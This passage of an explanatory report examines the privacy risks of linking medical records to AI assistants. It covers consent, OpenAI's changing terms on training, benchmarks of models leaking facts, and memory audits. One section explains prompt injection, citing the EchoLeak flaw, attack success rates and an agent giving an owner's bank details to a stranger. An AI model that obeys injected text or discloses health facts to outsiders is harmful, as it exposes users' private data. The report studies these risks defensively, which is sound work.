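These results largely support the theory, since the recipient, the purpose and the type of information all made a difference. They also suggest that consent has limits, because asking permission more than made up for the involvement of a technology company but not for a switch from research to marketing. Scores ranged from 2.56 for the least popular combination, a technology company using the data for marketing with no protections, to 3.81 for the most popular, a university hospital using it for research with all four protections.

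Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and got a very different result. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, whether the purpose was advertising or studying the risks of AI, or whether the conversations were about health. The ratings depended instead on whether users had known about the data collection and whether the data was anonymised.

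The studies used different scales, but converting Gupta's results to a 100-point scale allows a rough comparison. In Gupta's study, replacing a hospital with a technology company lowered willingness by about 4 points. Tran and colleagues estimated a rise of about 1 point for the same change, with a margin of error of roughly 2, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the difference. The difference may arise because people already regard chatbot conversations as private and object to anyone else receiving them. The estimated rating was only 41 even with a hospital as the recipient, advance consent, anonymous data and no identifying details. Participants may also have stopped noticing some details after reading so many similar scenarios.

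Neither study tested the flow that matters most here, in which a patient sends a medical record to an assistant for the patient's own benefit. Tran and colleagues came closest when they asked whether users would give a chatbot more data in return for more personal answers. On a scale where 50 was neutral, willingness averaged 63 for past chatbot conversations, 35 for search history, 21 for access to the user's device and 17 for email. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised willingness to share email only to 25. The researchers didn't ask about medical records, but reluctance to share email suggests that users may also resist agents that combine health data with other services.

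*Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* (Grande, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) found that 3,543 US adults considered some financial and social media data more sensitive than electronic health records. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults who used a voice assistant, every participant thought it appropriate to send answers from a health questionnaire to a doctor, and none thought it appropriate to send them to an Amazon representative. But one participant didn't want a doctor to know about some of the personal subjects she might explore with the assistant. A doctor can therefore also be the wrong recipient if the information began as a private question to the assistant.

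A survey of older US adults by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found a similar reluctance, with 69% uncomfortable sharing personal health information or medical documents with a health-specific AI tool. Among those who used AI, 11% had shared documents such as test results, and 4% had connected their medical records or wellness apps. Another 21% said they were likely to connect them in future. KFF's figures on uploading suggest that younger people may be more willing. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to let a diagnosis from a user's records influence a restaurant search, but no survey described here asked people whether they would accept this.

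## What users consent to and what they can take back

To connect a medical record, a patient has to agree to share it. Doctors and researchers usually treat consent as valid when people have the relevant information, understand it, choose freely and can change their minds later. The law has its own tests, but these conditions are a reasonable way to judge how meaningful a user's consent is.

ChatGPT does well on free choice, since people can ask it health questions without connecting anything. It does less well on the other conditions. Users have little say over which parts of a hospital record they share, and OpenAI changed two important terms within four months of the July launch.

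### What people know when they connect

OpenAI's July announcement shows a privacy screen among the setup steps, and the company's current Health Privacy Notice tells users that connected data can concern both physical and mental health. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the first version of the feature, OpenAI warned more bluntly that the data could include "anything that's in your record" and told people to connect only if they were comfortable with that. The current help page doesn't repeat the warning, which would still be useful because patients who have never read their doctors' notes can't know everything they are agreeing to share.

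Publishing information also doesn't mean people take it in. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Almost three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that demanded their first-born child as payment. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions list when installing a phone app, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People may read more carefully when a medical record is at stake, but it would be unwise to assume that everyone who agrees has understood.

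Even careful readers could misjudge some of ChatGPT's controls. In October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which stay hidden until the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with the device. According to OpenAI's release notes, locking a chat doesn't change the user's settings for training or retention. Someone who locks a conversation about a biopsy might wrongly assume that this stops OpenAI from using it to train its models.

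### Sharing a cholesterol test but not psychiatric notes

Users have the most choice over data from their phones. When they connect Apple Health or Android's Health Connect, they select which categories to share, so they could include sleep and leave out weight. For hospitals and clinics, OpenAI describes only a choice of which accounts to connect. If Ruth's family practice holds both her cholesterol results and notes about her depression, ChatGPT has no documented setting for sharing only the results.

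The practice's consent page might offer that choice. If it lets patients approve each type of FHIR data separately, Ruth could share her laboratory results and withhold clinical notes. But that would also withhold every other doctor's notes, including any that explained why she was having her cholesterol checked. If she also shared her list of medicines, an antidepressant on it could reveal much of what she wanted to keep private. Choosing by type lets patients withhold certain documents, but the same fact often appears elsewhere in the record.

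HealthEx's controls come closer to what Ruth wants because they would let her leave out an appointment about her depression and keep the rest of her notes. She would still need to check her lists of diagnoses and medicines.

With ChatGPT, she could instead upload the cholesterol result on its own. This shares much less of her record, but OpenAI's promise not to train on synced data doesn't cover uploaded files. She can also keep her record out of a particular conversation by using a temporary chat, which doesn't use plugins or memories unless she turns on personalisation when she starts it. That option has been available since August.

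### When ChatGPT asks before reading a record

In July, users had to approve each use of connected data in ChatGPT unless they had chosen to always allow it. On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections, which now use the user's general plugin setting. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it.

Reading a medical record counts as low-risk. OpenAI's release note for that day explains that, under the default, ChatGPT can use connected health data when relevant without asking each time. It makes an exception for sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the four settings:

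| Setting | Reading connected data | Sending or changing something |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions (default) | No prompt | No prompt if low-risk; otherwise ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | Usually no prompt |

The health plugin is read-only, so the last column matters mainly for other plugins, such as email. OpenAI may require extra review when an action could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, and it gives sharing health information as an example.

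By that standard, it is understandable that OpenAI treats reading a record in a private chat as low-risk, because nobody else sees the answer. But if Ruth's restaurant search mentions her cholesterol, OpenAI's November terms allow it to train on that conversation, depending on her settings. The July prompt let her say no before the diagnosis entered the chat.

Under the new default, a choice about one kind of data can also carry over to another. Someone may have picked a general plugin setting so that ChatGPT could search their Google Drive without interrupting them, and never thought about medical records. Likewise, a user who chose "Always ask" for all plugins keeps that protection when they connect a hospital.

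OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. This figure shows that most users had turned the prompts off, but not why. Some will have thought it over and trusted ChatGPT to decide when their records were relevant. Others may have been tired of the interruptions, which the July prompt let them end with a single click. (The 70% figure is separate from the similar one for health conversations outside the dedicated space.)

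A default that suits most users can be reasonable if the rest can easily change it. But up to 30% of users hadn't given standing permission, and new users who would also withhold it no longer see a prompt telling them they have a choice. They have to find the setting under Settings > Plugins > Health. It is also unclear whether the new default applies to people who connected before September. The release note limited the change to new connections, but OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention that limit, so earlier users have reason to check their setting.

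### How the terms on model training changed

Model training is a secondary use of health data, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the patient shared it for. OpenAI's promises about it have changed since January:

| Date | Synced medical records | Conversations that use them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 | Not used for training | Not used for training |
| 23 July 2026 | Not used for training | Not used, whatever the user's training setting |
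| 19 November 2026 | Not used for training | May be used, depending on the user's settings |

The November notice contradicts an earlier version of the help page, in which OpenAI ruled out training on these conversations "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". The notice gives the current position, and OpenAI has since changed the help page to match. The July announcement still contains the old promise, which could mislead someone who reads only that page.

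OpenAI's earliest promise was also less firm than it looked. On its first help page, OpenAI said several times that it didn't train on health conversations, files or memories. But in an answer about HIPAA on the same page, it said it didn't train on personal health data "by default", which left room for a later change. Few readers are likely to have noticed the qualifier.

The ChatGPT setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI train on a user's chats. It is on by default, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous site critical of AI. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a summary of the company's US policy of 10 September, also describes training on user content as opt-out. A user who has never opened the data controls has therefore probably left the setting on.

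OpenAI won't train on Ruth's synced cholesterol result, but it may train on a conversation in which ChatGPT quotes the same figure. People tend to ask about the results that worry them, so their conversations may contain some of the most sensitive parts of the record. The November terms also cover "content derived from" connected data, a phrase that OpenAI doesn't define. Elsewhere in the notice, OpenAI says users can choose whether to allow training on their memories as well as their conversations.

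OpenAI says it made these conversations available for training to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Real conversations could help the company find errors that fictional cases miss, such as treating an old prescription as current. But OpenAI could have sought the same benefit by asking people to opt in, so that anyone who agreed would have made a specific choice about their health conversations. The general setting covers conversations on any subject, and many people will have left it on before they connected a record.

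The November wording also narrows the promise about advertising. In July, OpenAI promised not to target ads using connected data or conversations that used it. The current notice repeats that promise only for the synced data. It no longer rules out using the conversations for ads, though this doesn't show that OpenAI does so, and its other advertising rules may prevent it. ConductAtlas reports that users on the Free and Go plans can receive personalised advertising.

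Synced records still have more protection than the same information would have elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* allows the company to train on information that ChatGPT accesses through ordinary plugins, such as Google Drive, if the user's training setting is on. ConductAtlas also lists uploaded files among the content that OpenAI may use. Uploading a hospital letter as a PDF could therefore expose the whole letter to training, while connecting the hospital exposes only what comes up in conversation. KFF's survey suggests that many people upload such documents.

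When Anthropic launched its record connections in January, it said it didn't use people's health data to train its models. OpenAI made a similar promise that month, so anyone choosing between assistants should check the current terms rather than the launch announcements, including whether a promise about "health data" covers conversations that quote a record.

### Agreeing to terms that later change

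The day after the January launch, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, warned that without a law or regulation to limit it, ChatGPT "can change the terms of its service at any time" (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). Ten months later, OpenAI withdrew its promise about conversations.

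Faisal notes that OpenAI updated the notice alongside the Android launch. Android users could therefore read the new terms before connecting their records, but many iPhone users had already connected theirs under the old ones. OpenAI says it may tell users about material changes, for example by email, but it doesn't promise to ask them to agree again. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the notice whether the November terms apply to earlier conversations. Someone who connected in July because OpenAI had ruled out training could reasonably feel that they never consented to the current arrangement.

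Such a user can still refuse, but has to know which control to use. Switching the health permission to "Always ask" restores July's prompts but leaves the connection in place, and OpenAI keeps its synced copy. Disconnecting the hospital removes that copy but not past conversations. A different setting controls whether those conversations are used for training, and memory has its own controls. Since 21 September, a Privacy Center has brought together links to these settings, which makes them easier to find. Copilot Health has a single delete control, which is simpler.

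Users can stop future training either by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" or by filing a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, and OpenAI says that either is enough. The AI Downside describes an online discussion in September in which some users reported that the setting had turned itself back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several in the European Union said that theirs had stayed off. These accounts are unverified, and OpenAI says it respects people's choices. Users who want to be sure could also file the request and check the setting occasionally. Neither method undoes past training, so opting out before the first conversation about a record protects more than opting out later.

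### Relatives, partners and children

Relatives named in a user's family history, such as Ruth's brother with schizophrenia, have no part in the decision to share it. OpenAI states in its notice that it collects information users provide about their family's health. Users can add to their family history by typing a request in a chat, and OpenAI's instructions don't include a step for asking the relative.

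Ruth's account contains all the controls over the entry about her brother, and he may never learn that the entry exists. If she mentions his illness in a conversation about her own risk, her training setting determines whether OpenAI may use what she wrote about him for training.

Leaving out the family history wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because some of Ruth's own results would reveal something about her relatives. If a genetic test showed she had inherited a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, any full sister would have about a 50% chance of carrying it too. Clinicians' notes can also contain details about a partner, such as an infection, a drinking problem or violence at home.

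People can't reasonably be required to get every relative's permission before discussing their own health. Doctors ask about family history because it changes their advice, and an assistant would give worse answers without information such as a father's early heart attack. But the relative's interest is stronger when the company uses the information for something else. Although Ruth has good reason to mention her brother's illness to ChatGPT, her need for advice doesn't justify training a model on it.

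Someone who knows their partner's portal password could try to connect the partner's record to their own assistant, because a correct login doesn't prove who typed it. HealthEx's identity check should make this harder, but OpenAI's instructions for connecting through a portal don't describe a similar check.

Carers often have good reasons to consult an assistant about someone else. OpenAI advises using a separate account or project for that person, which helps stop ChatGPT from confusing a mother's medicines with her daughter's. This doesn't show that the mother agreed to share her records, and the daughter's training setting would normally apply to her mother's documents.

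Whether a carer should upload another person's records depends partly on what that person can decide for themselves. If a mother can understand the request, her daughter can ask her, and if she says no, the daughter can still ask ChatGPT a general question without uploading anything. If the mother has advanced dementia, someone with authority to make decisions for her may have to weigh the benefit of better advice against her privacy. Parents routinely make such decisions for young children, but a child who later objects can't undo any training already done on their records.

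OpenAI launched ChatGPT's health feature for adults, but its help page describes a control that lets parents turn Health off for a teenager's linked account. Doing so disconnects the teenager's health sources and deletes the synced data, although existing chats remain. The teenager can see that the setting is off but can't change it while the accounts are linked. The control gives teenagers no say over their own records if a parent uploads them to the parent's account.

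## How an assistant itself can disclose health facts

An assistant can disclose a health fact even if its user chooses every privacy setting carefully and nobody breaks into OpenAI or an aggregator. It may mistakenly mention a diagnosis in a message to someone who has no reason to know it. A stranger may also write text that tricks the assistant into sending data out.

### A true fact in the wrong message

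Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT to email her manager and request Thursday afternoon off for an appointment. The manager needs to know the day and time. If the email also says that the appointment is to review her antidepressant, that will be accurate, but she can't take it back after the email is sent.

Researchers test for such mistakes by applying contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. They invent a person with many private facts and ask a model to write a message that needs only some of them. They then count the unsuitable facts the message includes and the needed facts it leaves out. They count omissions because a model could protect privacy by revealing nothing, but its message would be useless.

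*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed tests of this kind. It uses ten fictional adults, with an average of 147 facts each about areas such as health, money, work and relationships. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms at an emergency room. In one example, a model writes to a financial adviser for a man called Douglas Perry. The adviser needs his age, income and employment status. The message gives his age and income but leaves out his employment status, and it mentions his mild hypertension, which is unsuitable to share with the adviser.

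To decide which facts suited which task, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each pairing from the viewpoints of a person who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist and someone who rarely worries about privacy. They scored a fact only if all three agreed. On average, a task needed about 7 facts, about 84 were clearly unsuitable, and more than 50 were too debatable to count. Even someone who rarely worries about privacy would therefore probably object to the disclosures counted as unsuitable.

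Each model read all of a person's facts and wrote five messages for every task. Another model then checked which facts appeared in them.

| Model | Unsuitable facts disclosed at least once | Needed facts included, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's 25% means that about a quarter of a person's facts appeared in the wrong place at least once across all the tasks and all five attempts, not that a quarter of its messages contained an unsuitable fact. The figure was 0.1% with one message for a single task, and 9.6%, or roughly 14 facts per person, with one message for each of 40 tasks. A small risk in each message can add up for someone who uses an assistant every day.

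Some of the disclosures were medical. One message told a university's financial aid office that the user's doctor had increased his blood pressure medicine, and another told a bank's loan officer how much weight the user had lost. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 described symptoms to an emergency room, it included 70.5% of the health facts the staff needed, but it also disclosed 25% of the unsuitable health facts at least once. Telling GPT-5 to include only the minimum necessary reduced unsuitable disclosures, but it then left out more of what the recipient needed.

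The test made disclosure easier in one respect, because each model was given the whole profile and a note that these facts should be considered in writing the response. A product that fetches only relevant parts of a record would have fewer chances to make this mistake. GPT-5 was also judged against a standard it had helped to set. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the released data because many labels are missing and some facts make sense only alongside others. Some of the missing labels may be for debatable cases that Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left out.

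Earlier tests were simpler, often with only one secret to protect. In ConfAIde (2023), Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) had models act as agents with tools and showed that a model could correctly answer a question about a privacy norm, then break that norm while carrying out a task.

### Results for 2026 models

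Newer models still make these mistakes. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge whether messages written by AI agents in fictional scenarios leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. The researchers used these judgments to guide automated raters, which scored other models on 200 scenarios. Each model ran with ordinary instructions and again with instructions to protect privacy.

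| Model | Leaks, ordinary instructions | Leaks, privacy instructions | Omissions, ordinary instructions | Omissions, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 32.6% |

Privacy instructions reduced leaks for all three models, and only Claude left out more needed facts as a result. This was better than the result of the CIMemories test, although GPT-5.5 still leaked something in about one scenario in seven. Two people judging the same message agreed on what counted as a leak 78% of the time.

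In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to fictional email, calendars, documents and other services, and set them 936 tasks. In one, a recruiting coordinator wanted to send a hiring manager an update on job candidates. An agent running GPT-6 Astra wrote the update but included a note about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager wasn't entitled to see.

Claude Opus 5 leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Anthropic's software, Claude Code, and in 43.6% in another program. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so general incompetence doesn't explain the leaks. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

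These percentages are useful for comparing models but probably far too high as estimates for everyday use. The researchers reworded tasks to encourage fuller answers, then kept only those in which another agent had already leaked something. Tamber and colleagues also selected scenarios in which models had leaked.

Agents in the AgentCIScope test disclosed medical conditions and treatment history less often than general personal information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details, 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The lower rate for medical information is only partly reassuring for patients, because calendars leaked more than any other source, and a calendar entry for an oncology clinic can reveal almost as much as a diagnosis. An agent that withholds a cancer diagnosis might still treat the appointment as an ordinary scheduling detail.

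Most of these tests examine a finished message. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) instead simulated whole conversations in which one model held private information and another sought it. The models shared facts with people entitled to them, but also with people who weren't.

Whether a leak does harm often depends on whether the user reads the message before it is sent. If ChatGPT only drafts an email to a user's manager, the user can delete a sentence about her antidepressant. She doesn't have that chance if an agent sends the email by itself.

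### Facts kept in memory

An assistant can also bring up a health fact long after the conversation in which the user mentioned it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records but can create them from conversations about those records. So if Ruth asks about her antidepressant, ChatGPT could save a memory that she takes it.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memory of five assistants, including the companion chatbot Replika, in June and July. They created fictional users with 83 personal facts each and mentioned those facts in ordinary conversations, without ever asking the assistant to remember them. They then deleted the chats but kept the memories, and looked for the facts on the assistant's memory page and by questioning the assistant. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

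| Assistant | Facts it had stored | Facts on its memory page | Direct questions that revealed the fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health facts. Its memory page showed about half of everything it had stored, so a user who deleted every sensitive entry on the page would have missed a lot. After full deletion, ChatGPT could still reveal that one user had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

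The deletion results call for some caution because the test used only two fictional users, and Copilot's rate fell to 1.9% in a second version, so the outcome may vary between accounts. A company may also take longer than 48 hours to remove data from all its systems. The researchers used free accounts without connected records, and ordinary Copilot rather than Copilot Health. But the assistants are unlikely to have guessed the facts, which were deliberately unusual.

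In the second version of the test, users pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain a phrase like "remember this". Copilot then stored 65.1% of the facts, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A patient who pastes in a clinic letter for translation might unintentionally cause an assistant to store health facts, since such letters often tell people to remember things.

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an assistant would send stored facts to outsiders. Given prompts intended to draw facts from memory into an email, Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 facts to an outside recipient at least once. These included a miscarriage, severe anaemia and blackouts from heavy drinking. Gemini protected identifiers such as passport numbers much better. The researchers couldn't run this test on the other assistants because none would complete the email without help.

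### Training models to share less

Developers can train a model to make better decisions about what to share. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, first told models to work out which facts a task needed before writing anything. They then trained the models on invented tasks, rewarding them for including needed facts and penalising them for including others. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results on PrivacyLens, where another model scored helpfulness out of 3:

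| Model | Leaks: original | Leaks: reasoning first | Leaks: after training | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reasoning first | Helpfulness: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

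Reasoning made Mistral leak much less but also made it much less helpful. Training then restored its helpfulness and kept most of the privacy gain. Training reduced leaks by about a third for the three models that leaked most. Llama had leaked least before training, perhaps because it was also the least helpful, and training did not reduce its leaks.

Tamber and colleagues found that training a model to leak less can also make it omit more needed facts, depending on how it is rewarded. They trained a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, in two ways. When the reward came from a model trained mainly to spot leaks, the leak rate fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, but the omission rate rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. When the reward came from a model that had access to people's comments on similar messages, leaks fell almost as far, to 28.6%, and omissions fell slightly, to 51.2%. The second method made another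 small model, Qwen3-8B, omit more needed facts, so it doesn't always avoid the trade-off.

*It Takes Two* (2026) addresses the trade-off by teaching a model separately why a task needs certain facts and why others should stay private. It reports better results than Lan and colleagues' method. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), however, describes how ordinary training for helpfulness can lead a model to bring up private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers therefore need to repeat the privacy tests after improving an assistant in other ways.

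### Text written to mislead an assistant

A language model reads its user's request and other people's writing as one stream of text. If an email or web page contains words that look like an instruction, the model can mistake them for the user's. Security researchers call an attempt to exploit this confusion "prompt injection". Private data is at risk when an assistant can read it, reads content from outsiders and can send information out. Connecting both a medical record and an email account to ChatGPT may meet all three conditions, because ChatGPT could send information through the email plugin.

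In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Researchers at Aim Security, who named the flaw EchoLeak, had found that a hostile email could make the assistant expose data it had access to. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

An assistant can disclose private information simply because an outsider asks for it. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers put emails containing sensitive information in an agent's mailbox, then had someone other than its owner ask for them. The agent handed over an email containing the owner's unredacted Social Security number and bank account number. Nobody had labelled the information as secret, and medical records usually aren't labelled that way either.

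Anthropic publishes figures on how often such attacks succeed against its models. The success rate depends heavily on what the assistant is doing and how many attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

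Claude Opus 5, released in July, did far better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, among its safety tests for agents, Opus 5 improved most in resisting these attacks.

These are large improvements, but they don't make assistants immune. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar ones could be about 2%. The tests didn't involve medical records, and attackers can develop techniques that the tests didn't include. Anthropic notes that every web page, document and advertisement an agent opens could contain hostile instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

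Limiting what an assistant reads reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, examined whether medical agents looked up patients' identities for tasks that didn't require them. Claude Opus 4.8 never did. With no restrictions, GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials, but it never did under the two strictest policies. Three other models did so occasionally even under the strictest policy, mostly when the user falsely claimed to have approval or tried to override the rules.

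The final answer didn't contain the identifying details in roughly half to nine-tenths of those lookups under the strictest policy, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the unnecessary access. The same could happen with a connected record if an assistant opened psychiatric notes to answer a question about cholesterol and then didn't mention them.

### The safeguards around ChatGPT's health data

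OpenAI says additional safeguards check that sharing matches the user's request before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information. It says ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI has testers try to defeat these protections for connected health data, and says it uses the findings to strengthen them.

Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its help page reports what the testers found, how often the safeguards stop an unsuitable disclosure, or how often they block something the user wanted. OpenAI's extra encryption of connected data protects it from people who gain access to stored files, but it can't stop ChatGPT from putting a fact in the wrong email, because ChatGPT has to read the data to use it.

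Research on similar safeguards suggests that checking a message before sending it can prevent many leaks. Microsoft tested PrivacyChecker, a tool that has a model list each piece of information in a planned message, with its sender and recipient, and decide whether to share or withhold it. This reduced GPT-4o's leak rate on the PrivacyLens benchmark from 33.1% to 8.3%. With OpenAI's o3 working in live services, it reduced the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% on tasks involving two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% on tasks involving three. A task that combines a medical record, a calendar and email may therefore be harder to check.

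Lee and colleagues tested an earlier checkpoint, which decides whether an agent may open identifying information at all. Without it, one model under the strictest policy opened such information unnecessarily in 3.7% of trials without including it in the answer. The checkpoint reduced this to almost none. The versions that used a language model also blocked about 1% of the requests that needed the information. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers gave the checkpoint the same rule they had used to decide which tasks needed access.

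OpenAI's check should work best against hostile text, since a stranger's instruction to send a record wouldn't match anything the user asked for. It may be less effective when the user did ask for a message but ChatGPT included too much in it. For example, sending Ruth's training plan to her running partner matches her request, even if one line mentions heart medication.

Ruth could catch that line when asked to confirm the message, provided ChatGPT shows the whole message and she reads it. People may stop reading if they have to approve many harmless actions. Users who choose "Allow all actions" lose most of this protection, so someone who has connected a medical record would be safer with "Allow read actions".

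### Someone else using the account

The simplest way to see another person's health information is to pick up their unlocked phone. ChatGPT's Health tab lets users browse synced records and return to past health conversations, and anyone else who opens the account can do the same. A partner, parent or flatmate is more likely to get that chance than a hacker. OpenAI's check on sharing wouldn't prevent this, because nothing is sent to another plugin.

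A patient portal carries the same risk, but an assistant can make the search quicker because it may hold records from several providers and can summarise them for someone who doesn't understand medical terms. The intruder may not need to open the records. In the FORGETMENOT audit, general questions such as "What do you remember about me?" led ChatGPT to reveal 26 of the 83 facts, and specific questions revealed many more.

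When a family shares one account, the assistant can reveal one member's health facts to another without anyone intending to snoop. A teenager's question about contraception could influence an answer that a parent receives later, and Jarin and colleagues warn that unreliable deletion could leave such facts available to the next person. The best protection is separate accounts, along with a second login step and a device passcode that relatives don't know. ChatGPT's locked chats can hide a conversation, but users should also check whether the related records are still visible in the Health tab and whether ChatGPT will answer questions about them.

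Even these precautions may not protect someone living with an abusive partner, because the partner may demand the passcode. A connected record could reveal a pregnancy test, a clinic visit or an injury the patient described to a doctor. Asking a general question in a temporary chat, without connecting a record, would leave much less for the partner to find.

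## What past breaches and misuse of health data show

A partner who picks up an unlocked phone can read one person's records, while a hacker who breaks into a hospital's contractor can take the records of millions. AI assistants have been connected to medical records for less than a year, too short a time to show how often thieves will reach the data. But hospitals, insurers and health apps have held the same kinds of data for much longer, and their history includes both breaches and companies that deliberately passed health data on.

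### US breaches since 2009

US health providers, insurers and their contractors must report breaches to the health department, which publishes every case affecting 500 or more people on its breach portal. The figures to 2023 in this table come from *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025). Most of the later ones come from The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* and *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. The hacking share includes other IT incidents because the portal doesn't separate the two.

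| Year of report | Large breaches | People affected (millions) | Share due to hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 216 | 6.1 | 4% |
| 2011 | 200 | 13.2 | 9% |
| 2012 | 218 | 2.9 | 8% |
| 2013 | 276 | 7.0 | 11% |
| 2014 | 314 | 19.1 | 12% |
| 2015 | 269 | 112.5 | 20% |
| 2016 | 328 | 16.7 | 35% |
| 2017 | 358 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2018 | 369 | 15.2 | 45% |
| 2019 | 511 | 45.0 | 61% |
| 2020 | 663 | 35.3 | 69% |
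| 2021 | 715 | 60.2 | 77% |
| 2022 | 720 | 57.7 | 79% |
| 2023 | 745 | 166.5 | 81% |
| 2024 | 741 | 289.8 | 81% |
| 2025 | 805 | about 139 | over 80% |
| 2026, to 25 August | 529 | almost 34 by June | – |

In the early years, most reports concerned lost or stolen laptops, disks and paper files. Such reports are now rare because thieves can't read encrypted laptops and, with cloud storage, many laptops no longer hold patient files. Most reports now concern hacking. Hospitals have become better at noticing intruders, so the early figures probably miss some attacks, but The HIPAA Journal still describes the increase in hacking as massive.

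The number of people affected varies so much because a few very large breaches make up much of the total. Without the attack on Change Healthcare, the 2024 total would be 97 million instead of 290 million. The total for 2009 to 2025 is more than a billion, nearly three times the US population, so many people must have been counted more than once.

Recent totals can also change a lot after the year ends. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* gave an early count of at least 61.6 million people for 2025. By June 2026 the figure had more than doubled, largely because Conduent, a contractor, had finished counting the 62 million people affected by its breach. Totals for 2026 are also provisional. In June, The HIPAA Journal (2026) counted 22% fewer people affected than at the same point in 2025, but by the end of August it reported more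 people affected than a year earlier, from fewer breaches.

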